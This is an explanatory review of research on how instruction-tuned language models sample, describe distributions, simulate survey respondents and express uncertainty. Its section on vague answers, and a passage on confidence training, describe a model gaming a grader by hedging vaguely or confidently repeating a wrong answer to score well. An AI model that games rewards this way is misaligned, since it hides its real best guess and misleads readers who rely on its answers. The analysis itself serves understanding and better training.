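Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested random choices mainly with GPT-4o, sending each prompt 200 times at temperature 1. When asked for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. It returned 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of simulated coin flips. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Five other tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also favoured particular numbers (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1).

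Jang and colleagues also stated the distribution they wanted in the prompt. When they told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A all 200 times, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model never gave 2, 3 or 4, but it also never gave 5.

The token probabilities were far from a 70/30 split. Without the target in the prompt, the odds of A against B were about 665 to 1. With the target, they were about 2.5 million to 1, so stating that B should have a 30% share made B much less likely. OpenAI's maximum temperature of 2 is too low to correct this. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds, and reducing that from 14.75 to log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, would take a temperature of about 17.

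Jang and colleagues compared models using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they don't overlap. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has a distance of (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

### What instruction tuning changes

The next experiment compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five targets: a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, a five-way distribution with two peaks of 40% each, and another with a single peak of 50%. The table gives the average distance from the target.

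| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always gave one of the likeliest answers would have distances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 on these targets, an average of 0.54. The tuned Qwen model had exactly these distances, as if it always gave one of the likeliest answers, although the task called for matching the target distribution. The tuned Llama model did better than its base version on the 70/30 split, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15, but worse on the other four targets. The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three failed on both uneven five-way targets.

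Jang and colleagues gave the base models three worked examples in the prompt and gave the tuned models none, which might explain part of the gap. To check this, they kept the examples in the prompt and added a multiple of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125% of it. Only the weights changed, so the tuning must be responsible for most of the gap.

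OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, has a checkpoint for every training stage, so the distance can be measured after each one. It grew from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage started from the previous one, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do alone. But the distance had already grown after SFT, before any training on preferences or rewards, and the tuned Mistral model, whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, has the same problem. We would expect this if the example responses are mostly best guesses, like those of the 100 demonstrators who all wrote A.

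Further training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained from the same Qwen base model on trillions more tokens without instructions, had an average distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

### Describing the distribution instead

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with the same five targets. Eight asked for one draw per call, and two asked for the whole distribution in a single call. These are the most informative ones:

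| Prompt | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| One draw, after a report of the model's earlier answers | 0.47 |
| One draw, with a warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| One draw, after 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One draw, after silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| One draw, with an explicit sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
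| The probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

The algorithm had the model pick a number between 0 and 1, then give the answer whose interval contained that number. Each interval's length matched the answer's target proportion. This would have worked with a good source of random numbers, but the model's picks clustered near the middle. For the uniform target, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.29 for uniform draws.

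The warning about mode collapse helped with the 70/30 split, cutting the distance from 0.30 to 0.125, but it raised the distance on both uneven five-way targets. On the target with two peaks, the distance rose from 0.60 to 0.78. Always answering with one peak would give 0.60, so the model must often have given answers that were supposed to be rare.

The lists of 20 match the target distribution more closely than random draws would. For the uniform choice from 1 to 5, ten lists contained 200 numbers, and each of the five appeared exactly 40 times. Two hundred independent draws would miss the target by about 0.06 on average. The lists therefore describe the distribution by example, and anyone who needs a random draw still has to pick an entry at random. For the stated probabilities, Jang and colleagues made the 200 draws with an ordinary random-number generator, and the remaining distance of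 0.03 is no more than the error expected from that generator.

### A hundred simulated respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe an invented person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person, and repeat this for many people. Jang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, each with a five-point scale. They described 100 people by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked GPT-4o to answer each question once as each person.

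The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's real results. When Jang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o once per question for the distribution of the public's answers, without describing anybody, the distance was 0.22.

Repeated calls show why the simulated respondents did badly. Jang and colleagues chose 100 combinations of a person and a question and ran each one 50 times. In 57 of them the model gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time. A fixed answer may be the best guess about one person, but pooling these guesses can misrepresent the group. If 60% of every demographic group agrees with a statement, every simulated respondent will agree, and the distance from the real 60/40 split will be 0.4 no matter how many respondents are simulated.

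Copying the characteristics of the people who had actually answered each Pew question didn't help Jang and colleagues. The distance was 0.48, not significantly different from 0.46. The description also did better than simulated respondents with three smaller open models: 0.29 compared with 0.44 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.24 compared with 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.24 compared with 0.47 for Qwen3-8B.

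A distance of 0.22 is still large, since 22% of the described public would have to change their answers to match the real public. But on the quarter of the questions that GPT-4o described worst, the description's distance was 0.34 and the simulated respondents' was 0.49, so simulated respondents weren't a safer choice on those questions.

A description can't replace respondents in a simulation where each person's answer affects what happens next. For such simulations, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description from call to call. The distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Any added variety would cause some of this drop, but the differences between Democratic and Republican personas also became closer to those in Pew's data, with the correlation across questions rising from 0.57 to 0.68. The fixed answers therefore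 depended partly on details of the prompt unrelated to the person.

### Copying the prompt or answering another question

The prompts contained the artificial targets, so a distance of 0.03 for those targets shows little more than that GPT-4o can restate an instruction. The survey prompts didn't contain Pew's results, but Pew publishes them, and some may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Exact recall would have given a distance much closer to zero than 0.22, though partial recall could still have helped. Jang and colleagues warn that the model's descriptions may be less accurate for populations the training data don't cover, and that nobody can check this in advance without real data.

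A model may instead treat a request for one answer as a request for the best one. A lot of the evidence fits this. The answer moved from A to B when B became likelier, the tuned Qwen model maximised on all five targets, and the most sensible reply to "What would this person say?" is usually the likeliest one. The swap rules out a fixed habit of saying A, but it doesn't rule out a habit of always giving the best guess.

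Two other results are evidence against a simple misunderstanding of the request. GPT-4o still favoured 42 when asked for a uniform random integer, which has no best value. Average distances also stayed above 0.4 even when the prompts reported the model's earlier answers, or named mode collapse and told it to compensate, which made the request about as clear as it could be. The experiment with partly tuned weights shows that wording alone can't explain the gap between base and tuned models, but it doesn't rule out a misunderstanding, because tuning may have taught the model to treat such wording as a request for the best answer.

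The "cannot" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. The tuned Llama model sampled a 70/30 split almost perfectly, and silent step-by-step reasoning brought GPT-4o's fair coin to a distance of 0.11. Fine-tuning a model on real random draws would be a better test. If Skobelev and colleagues' argument is right, this should move the model's probabilities towards the target. Jang and colleagues suggest a training loss that matches stated distributions but didn't try it.

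### Verbalized sampling

Earlier work had found that asking a model to describe a distribution gives more accurate results than sampling its answers repeatedly, both for opinions and for coin flips. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse partly to raters' preference for familiar text, turned this idea into a general prompting method called verbalized sampling. VentureBeat quotes the prompt as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution."

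Asking for several answers at once can produce variety even when a model always gives its most likely reply, because that reply depends on the request. If a user asks for one joke about coffee, the model gives the joke to which it assigns the highest probability. If the user asks for five, the most likely reply is a list of five different jokes, and the user can choose one at random.

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, without reducing factual accuracy or safety, and that more capable models gained more from it. They also found that on open-ended questions with many correct answers, models covered more of those answers with about the same precision, and the distribution of answers was closer to that in pretraining data. On the 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.23 for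 verbalized sampling and 0.22 for their own description, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 89.3% of the possible answers with verbalized sampling and 92.4% with the plain request, while GPT-4o covered 77.6% and 92.8%. The two prompts also put the instruction in different places, which affected GPT-4o's coverage more than asking for probabilities did. With both instructions in the system prompt, asking for probabilities raised GPT-4o's coverage slightly, from 76.3% to 77.6%.

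It is also unclear what the stated probabilities refer to. Zhang and colleagues checked them against how often each answer, such as the name of a US state, occurs in a body of text. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that this frequency is different from the probability that an event will happen. Frequency in text can be measured even for answers that can't be true or false, such as jokes.

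### Several weighted estimates of one number

Jhang adapted the method to ordinary probability judgements by asking for five estimates of a probability, each with a weight, and taking the weighted mean. In one example, Jhang asked GPT-6.1 Sol for the chance that a man who spends his weekends birdwatching both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a local birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2%. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.9%.

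*Hearsay or Fact?*, from October 2026, tested how such estimates respond to evidence. If the ground is wet and passers-by have umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make that less likely. Jhang asked for probabilities before and after sentences like these, using 15 combinations of a model and a way of running it. With five estimates, answers of at most 5% or at least 95% became 6.5 to 39 percentage points less common across all 15 combinations.

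The weighted means usually responded less to the evidence than the direct answers did. OLMo-2-7B's direct answers moved 20.0 points in the right direction on average, while its weighted means moved only 6.3. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 25.3 and 22.8. Across the 15 combinations, the weighted mean's average movement ranged from 13.7 points less than the direct answer's to 0.5 points more. The data give only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so they can't show whether the larger or the smaller movement was closer to correct. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the estimate with the highest weight moved more than the weighted mean did.

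Jhang (2026) used problems with exact answers in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Some required the model to update a probability with new evidence using Bayes' rule. Others stated the same rates as either successes or failures to test whether the wording changed the answer. The table gives average errors across four models, in percentage points.

| Request | Bayesian problems | Success or failure wording |
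|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic first, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for several estimates nearly eliminated the errors on the wording problems but made the Bayesian answers worse. Asking for weights as well increased both errors, by 2.75 and 2.05 points. When Jhang ignored the weights when averaging those estimates, the errors changed by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves.

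A Bayesian problem has one right answer, unlike a request for jokes, so there is no variety to recover. Any alternatives the model lists to the correct number are wrong, which may be why the errors grew, although Jhang's experiments don't identify the cause. Having the model work out the answer first gave better results than any list.

### Views that training has suppressed

To describe the public's opinions, a model must be able to predict what people with different views would say. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training towards one view damages this ability. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural disagreement such as individualism versus collectivism. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose one side, then explicitly told the models to answer from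 one side or the other.

Before this training, the models followed instructions well for both sides. Early in the first pass through the data, they came to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions when given no instruction. With further training, they also became worse at taking the opposing side when told to. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty made the decline greater for DPO and RLHF. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, but they later became worse at this too.

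To test whether the models could no longer identify the opposing view or could identify it but didn't express it, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked which of the two options matched it. On most of the questions where the instructions failed, the model also couldn't identify the matching option. They then took Llama models that failed almost completely at both tasks and briefly trained them to identify the options for both sides. On new questions, the success rates for identifying the options and for following the instructions both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained preference when given no instruction. The opposing view was therefore easy to restore, but the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so part of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

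The main experiments used instructions, not worked examples, so they did not test whether a few examples of the opposing view would bring it back without further training. When Jang and colleagues put 20 random draws in the right proportions into the prompt as examples, GPT-4o's average distance fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. Copying one consistent view may be easier than copying a proportion, because every example points to the same kind of answer.

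The training here was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models are trained for a mixture of aims. The results show what strong training towards one view can do, but they don't measure how much any released model has lost.

### The pull towards an ideal

A request for a typical value can also return a number shifted toward the ideal. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 separately for the average, the ideal, and the first number that came to mind for each of 40 quantities. For the hours of television a person watches in a day, GPT-4 at temperature zero gave an average of 3.5, an ideal of 2, and a first number of 2.5, which is two thirds of the way from the average to the ideal.

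They repeated this ten times for each question at temperature 0.8 and got usable results for 36 quantities. In 24 of them, the sample value was on the same side of the average as the ideal. If each direction were equally likely, at least 24 would fall on that side about 3% of the time. The shift for television was much smaller here, from 3.36 to 3.25 hours, with an ideal of 1.85.

The 24 out of 36 is weak evidence, however, because the sample values look wrong. They include 3.7 calories a day and 3.2 hours of sleep a night, and 28 of the 36 lie between 2 and 5. Most of the quantities were things like lies, cigarettes or parking tickets, where the ideal is below the average. A model that answered 3 to every question would have been on the ideal side of the average for 26 of the 36 quantities, compared with 24 for GPT-4.

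In a more convincing experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the weekly hours that 100 people spent on an invented hobby, "glubbing". The hours were drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, and each number had a grade. One version of the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave the best grades to high numbers, while another gave the best grades to low numbers. The averages that GPT-4 reported did not differ significantly from the average of the data. But the number it reported as coming to mind shifted towards the better grades, according to *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), which summarises a later version of the research.

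The bell curve for glubbing has its mean, median and mode all at 45, so any other answer is none of the three. The television example can't establish this, because a few people watch far more than everybody else. The median is therefore probably below the mean, and 2.5 hours might be the median.

Suppose the model draws a number x with probability proportional to p(x) exp(kx), where p is the bell curve and k measures how strongly the model favors higher numbers. This has the same form as the optimum of preference training, with kx in place of reward divided by β. The result is another bell curve with the same width and a mean of 45 + 100k. The typical answer is 50 hours at k = 0.05 and 40 hours at k = −0.05. The hours of the 100 people are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on what the model treats as good as well as on the distribution of those hours.

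The wording of the questions may explain part of the shift. The television question was about the number of hours "for a person to watch in a day", which sounds a little like a request for advice, and the prompt about healthy glubbing included the statement that doctors recommend as much of it as possible. A control version without grades gives a baseline but doesn't separate these two readings. Asking for the hours of one randomly chosen person would be a fairer test.

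*A Theory of LLM Sampling* reports the same pull across 500 real concepts and 15 models, and found it stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning. In another test, GPT-4 played a doctor and gave recovery times for patients. Its times were below average significantly more often than chance would predict, consistent with its ideal recovery time being shorter than average. A hospital that used such numbers to plan its beds would expect beds to be free too soon.

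## Hedged answers: can one response report the whole distribution?

One response can contain several answers. Suppose many people ask a model who Australia's first prime minister was, and it names Edmund Barton 78% of the time, Alfred Deakin 18% and someone else 4%. How much each person learns about these probabilities depends on what the response they get includes.

| Response | What it preserves of the distribution |
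|---|---|
| "Edmund Barton." | The most common answer, if the model uses greedy decoding |
| "Edmund Barton. I'm 78% sure." | The most common answer and its probability |
| "Probably Edmund Barton (78%), but possibly Alfred Deakin (18%)." | The main answers and their probabilities |

A reader given only a confidence level can't tell whether the other 22% is on one alternative or spread across twenty. Naming Deakin lets the reader know which alternative to check.

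For a number, a full description also removes the need to guess which loss the reader cares about. In the product-review example, a reader who sees the probabilities of all five ratings can work out the mode, median or mean, whichever suits their purpose. "One star, 35% sure" doesn't give enough information for this. Even if no other rating is more likely than one star, the mean could be anywhere from 1.95 to 3.30.

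### Predicting a missing word

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, tested whether language models can describe their own answers this fully. Their standard is that a summary should let a reader predict the model's further answers exactly as a large set of its earlier answers would. If A is the set of earlier answers, S the summary and B a new answer, an ideal summary satisfies

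p(B | A) = p(B | S).

A summary fails if it leaves out Deakin, because the model says Deakin 18% of the time and the summary's reader wouldn't expect that. It also fails if it adds a name the model never gives, or if it lists the right names with the wrong probabilities.

Comparing probabilities for whole answers is difficult, so Kirchhof and colleagues compare them one word at a time. They prove that, under mild conditions, the equation holds for whole answers if and only if it holds for each missing word, given the rest of the answer. To test a summary, they hide one word of a new answer, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901", and have a judge model predict it twice, once given 50 sampled answers and once given only the summary. In their illustration, the judge assigns "Barton" 0.78 and "Deakin" 0.18 with the samples, but 0.70 and 0.28 with the summary.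 They repeat this for every word except very common ones in 50 new answers to each question. The score is the average distance between the two predictions, so zero is perfect. They flatten the judge's predictions before comparing them, so the scores are useful mainly for ranking methods.

To validate the test, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash write better and worse summaries of the same sampled answers. The table shows how often the test ranked the better summary higher, alongside results from a judge model that simply rated the summaries.

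| Better summary compared with | SelfReflect | Direct rating by a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| One with altered facts | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| One that omits some possibilities and details | 93.2% | 47.3% |
| One that gives only the majority answer | 85.3% | 19.4% |
| A list joined by "or", without likelihoods | 72.8% | 34.6% |

The judge model could detect false statements, but it usually rated a confident majority answer above a faithful description of the alternatives. SelfReflect did much better, although it was least reliable at giving credit for stated likelihoods.

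People then read ten sampled answers to each of 200 trivia questions and chose the better of two summaries, with five raters per comparison. Agreement between SelfReflect and the majority was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.72 between individual raters. But when the choice was between a greedy answer and a summary written after reasoning, SelfReflect's agreement with the majority was only 0.33, and the raters also agreed less with each other (0.45). The paper's main negative result relies on comparisons of this kind, so small differences there deserve some caution.

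The test also ignores length. Pasting 50 sampled answers into one response would probably score very well, as Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge, but few people would want to read a response that long.

### Hidden alternatives and invented doubt

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on 3,000 factual questions. Each model gave its greedy answer, tried to summarise its possible answers in one response, and summarised 10 or 20 of its own samples. This table shows some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

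| Model | Greedy answer | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 101 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B | 96 | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 103 | 104 | 89 |

Nineteen of the 20 models improved on the greedy answer after reading the samples. Without samples, only three of the smaller models improved on it, by at most two points. QwQ and the other models trained to reason did no better than the rest.

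A greedy answer is hard to beat because it is already the ideal summary when all the samples agree, as they did on about half the questions for Qwen2.5 72B. For this model, Kirchhof and colleagues also checked whether the samples and the reasoned summary contained one answer or several:

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

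The samples differed on 7 + 39 = 46% of the questions, and a greedy answer would have omitted the alternatives on all of them. The reasoned summary omitted them on only 7% of all questions, but on another 36% it gave several answers when the samples agreed. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the doubt in the summaries as nearly independent of the doubt in the samples, but the figures show a weak connection. The summary gave several answers on 85% of the questions where the samples differed and on 67% of those where they agreed. Seeing several answers should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the samples differed only from 46% to 52%, while seeing one answer should lower it to 28%.

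Some of the invented doubt may still have been useful. A judge model found the correct answer in 74.1% of the reasoned summaries and 71.3% of the greedy answers. A response that names more possibilities has more chances to include the right answer, even if the model would never have given that answer alone.

Model-written summaries of 20 samples contained the correct answer 76.0% of the time and scored about as well as summaries that people wrote from samples. The models can therefore summarize well when given the samples. The method takes about 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 for a greedy answer.

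Training on such summaries didn't remove the need for samples. Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries, using SFT, DPO or both. SFT improved the score on the training questions but not on new ones, so the model had probably memorised particular summaries.

This is compatible with the finding that GPT-4o describes distributions much better than it samples from them, because those distributions were either in the prompt or about the public, whose opinions appear in many texts. No text lists what this model would say if asked the same question 50 times. A model can still contain this information, as Piskorz and colleagues' probes showed for numbers, but putting it into words is a separate ability.

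Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Podolak and Verma found in *Read Your Own Mind* that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Forcing it to reason at length before its final answer made its stated confidence much more reliable, even on simple factual questions. This is consistent with the results from SelfReflect, since stating one number is easier than listing every alternative with its likelihood.

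### What a model means by "probably"

Most hedges are words, and a reader has to know how much doubt each word expresses. A model could use "perhaps" unusually, for answers it nearly always repeats, and the word would still be informative if the model used it consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. For each hedge, they calculated the share of resampled responses that didn't contradict a sentence containing it, averaged over all such sentences.

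A reader who learned these averages for GPT-5 on one dataset and used them to interpret new responses from that dataset would misjudge the agreement among resampled answers by 11 percentage points on average. On a different dataset, the error would be 26 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 8 and 12 points, but the agreement indicated by its hedges also varied very little from one hedge to another.

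The order of the hedges, from most to least doubtful, looked more stable across datasets, but mostly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. With it included, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39. A reader may therefore not be able to infer much from a model's choice between "probably" and "possibly".

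### Whether repetition shows confidence

SelfReflect and Liu and Cohan's study both compare what a model writes with what it would say if asked again. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, had proposed this standard for hedges. A response is faithful if its decisiveness matches the model's confidence in each claim, so its score is

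1 − average distance between decisiveness and confidence.

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim after reading only the response. To measure confidence, Yona and colleagues drew 20 more answers and counted the share that didn't contradict the claim. If a model says "He was born in 1961" without a hedge, but half of its other answers give a different year, decisiveness is high and confidence is about 0.5.

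The test covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on factual questions, with scores averaged evenly across ten levels of confidence. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 while its confidence ranges from 0 to 1. With an ordinary prompt, the models didn't hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on a dataset about obscure people and things, but the hedges were only weakly related to the models' measured confidence.

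Wagner and Abend object to treating repetition as a sign of confidence. In their example, two models are asked when an economist named Mark Bils was born. One answers "March 22, 1958", and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If the goal is accuracy, both should give this date every time, as long as no other date is likelier. Repetition therefore shows only which date the model rates most likely, and the hedge is about the chance that this date is right. For this reason, Wagner and Abend are not surprised by the gap that Yona and colleagues measured, and they reject the conclusion that models convey uncertainty poorly.

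Suppose the date has a 60% chance of being right, and the model always gives it with a hedge that readers take to mean 60%. All 20 extra answers agree, so the measured confidence is 1 and the formula gives a score of 0.6. If the model drops the hedge, its score rises to 1, although the date is no more likely to be correct. This happens because the formula compares decisiveness, which is a probability of being true, with measured confidence, which is a probability of being repeated. The two should match only if the model repeats its answers as often as they are right.

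But the models in the experiment didn't behave like Wagner and Abend's ideal predictor. On the dataset of obscure facts, even the most consistent model had an average confidence of only about 0.8, so on average about a fifth of its other answers contradicted the one it gave. Yona and colleagues tried to include only questions with one correct answer. When two people ask such a question and get contradictory answers, at least one answer is false, and neither person is warned. Wagner and Abend's argument explains why a model might repeat an uncertain answer, but it doesn't justify giving different answers with equal assurance.

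Although disagreement among samples is therefore a good reason to hedge, agreement is a poor reason to sound certain, especially after preference optimisation, which can turn a 60/40 split into 98/2. A model that then gave its favoured answer without hedging would score well on the measure because training had removed most of the disagreement among its samples.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, restated the standard with an explicit meaning. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They also list how to preserve a base model's uncertainty through later training as an open problem. Their definition avoids some of Wagner and Abend's objection, but readers would have to understand confidence in an unusual way. Someone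 who hears that a doctor is confident in a diagnosis wants to know whether it is right, and would get little reassurance from hearing the doctor repeat it.

### Three standards of honesty

Suppose a model always answers "appendicitis" for a certain description, its hidden states represent a 60% probability of appendicitis, and the diagnosis turns out to be right for 50% of such patients. If someone asks how sure the model is, the honest number depends on the standard:

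| The stated confidence should match | Honest answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's sampled answers | 100% | Ask again and compare the answers |
| Accuracy | 50% | Compare many answers with a key |
| What the model internally represents | 60% | Interpret its hidden states |

When base models answer factual questions directly, the standard based on samples and the standard based on accuracy give similar results, but training on preferences or rewards can make those results differ.

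Checking a model against its samples requires no answer key, so researchers can apply this standard to questions nobody has answered. But a model can pass by confidently repeating the same mistake. Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases honest mistakes and think that only more knowledge can fix them.

Accuracy is closer to what a reader wants to know, but matching it on average isn't enough. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its hedges don't help a reader tell good answers from bad ones. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They argue that instead of withholding answers, the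 model should give them with suitable hedges, which keeps the useful information while warning the reader.

Matching what a model internally represents comes closest to the everyday meaning of honesty, but nobody has an agreed way to measure it. In June 2026, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three measures to the same chains of reasoning. One combines token probabilities with hidden states, another uses token probabilities alone, and the last resamples each step and counts how often the new versions are consistent with the original. These are the averages for two models, on mathematics competition problems (AIME) and on a set of very hard expert questions (HLE):

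| | DeepSeek-R1-8B on AIME | QwQ-32B on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Confidence from hidden states | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Confidence from resampling | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of the final answer | 0.63 | 0.11 |

On AIME, DeepSeek's wording was overconfident by two of the measures and underconfident by the third. On HLE, QwQ's wording was less confident than all three measures, yet far more confident than its 11% accuracy would justify. The comparison with accuracy is loose, because decisiveness and confidence are averaged over the reasoning steps rather than judged on the final answer. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in scale. For example, the token-probability measure is an average logarithm divided by 8 and limited to between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.91 is not a probability of 91%.

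Gani and colleagues also found that training models to reason didn't by itself make their wording more faithful, and that prompts that help ordinary models hedge mostly failed with reasoning models.

A developer can train for more than one standard at once. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models write their confidence after each sentence and rewarded them mainly for matching it to the agreement among resampled responses. They added smaller rewards for correct answers and for calibration against accuracy, because earlier work had found a trade-off between matching samples and matching accuracy. Without these extra rewards, a model could in principle get full marks by giving the same wrong answer every time with 100% confidence.

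The method also has the model predict how faithful its own confidences are. If a response is more faithful than average, an accurate prediction can as much as double the training update. Another language model turns the numerical confidences into hedging words, so a developer can change the style without repeating the training. Liu and colleagues report results up to 63% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the improvement carried over to tasks outside the single dataset used for training.

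This result is more encouraging than the failed fine-tuning in SelfReflect, but the task was easier. These models learned to attach a number to each sentence, whereas Kirchhof and colleagues wanted a description of all the alternatives. Puri and colleagues trained models to write lists of diagnoses, which are closer to such a description, but the reward compares each confidence with the correct answers rather than with the model's own samples.

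### When a vague answer pays

A model can also hedge because hedging earns more reward. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct specific diagnosis, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.6 for "This could be one of several abdominal conditions", whatever the patient has. If the model's best guess has probability p, a specific answer earns p on average, so the vague answer is the Bayes act whenever p is below 0.6.

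A model that is 55% sure of appendicitis and one that is 5% sure of its best guess would both give this vague answer. Someone who knows the reward can infer only that p was below 0.6. Someone who doesn't know it may not realise that the model had a best guess. The response is much like "I don't know" under an abstention threshold, except that it looks like an answer.

Changing the reward for vagueness only changes how probable a specific diagnosis must be before the model gives it. With a reward of 0.3, the model would state a diagnosis that has a 31% chance of being right in the same way as one with a 99% chance. To get the model to report the probability itself, the developer has to reward accurate stated confidences, for instance with the squared-error score.

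If a model can narrow a painter's birth only to a decade, "in the 1950s" is more honest and more useful than an exact date that is almost certainly wrong. But if vagueness earned a flat reward, "in the twentieth century" would score just as well. Yona and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to give less specific answers when they were unsure of the details. Scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54, no better than with the ordinary prompt.

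Raters may also dislike hedges. Suppose they deduct 0.1 from any response that expresses doubt and otherwise score only whether the answer is right. Adding "I'm not sure" doesn't make an answer more accurate, so the version without it always scores higher. Under the formula for preference optimisation, the deduction divides the odds of the hedged version against the plain one by exp(0.1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. A mild dislike of hedging could therefore remove nearly all of it, even from answers that are often wrong.

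It is less clear how strong this dislike is in practice. Yona, Geva and Matias discuss the view that users prefer decisive answers and that this is partly why models trained with RLHF sound decisive. They raise it as a possible objection to their proposal but don't test it. They reply that a model can limit its hedges to particular claims, such as one date or one line of code, and that they aren't asking for hedges in creative writing. Grading can certainly discourage models from expressing doubt, as it does in the benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

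The decisive tone of tuned models is weak evidence that raters are biased against hedging, because base models also rarely express doubt, as Yona, Geva and Matias note. Much of their training text sounds authoritative. A better test would have people and reward models compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in the hedge, using some answers that are right and some that are wrong. Reliable raters would prefer the hedged version only when the answer is wrong, while biased raters would always prefer the plain version.

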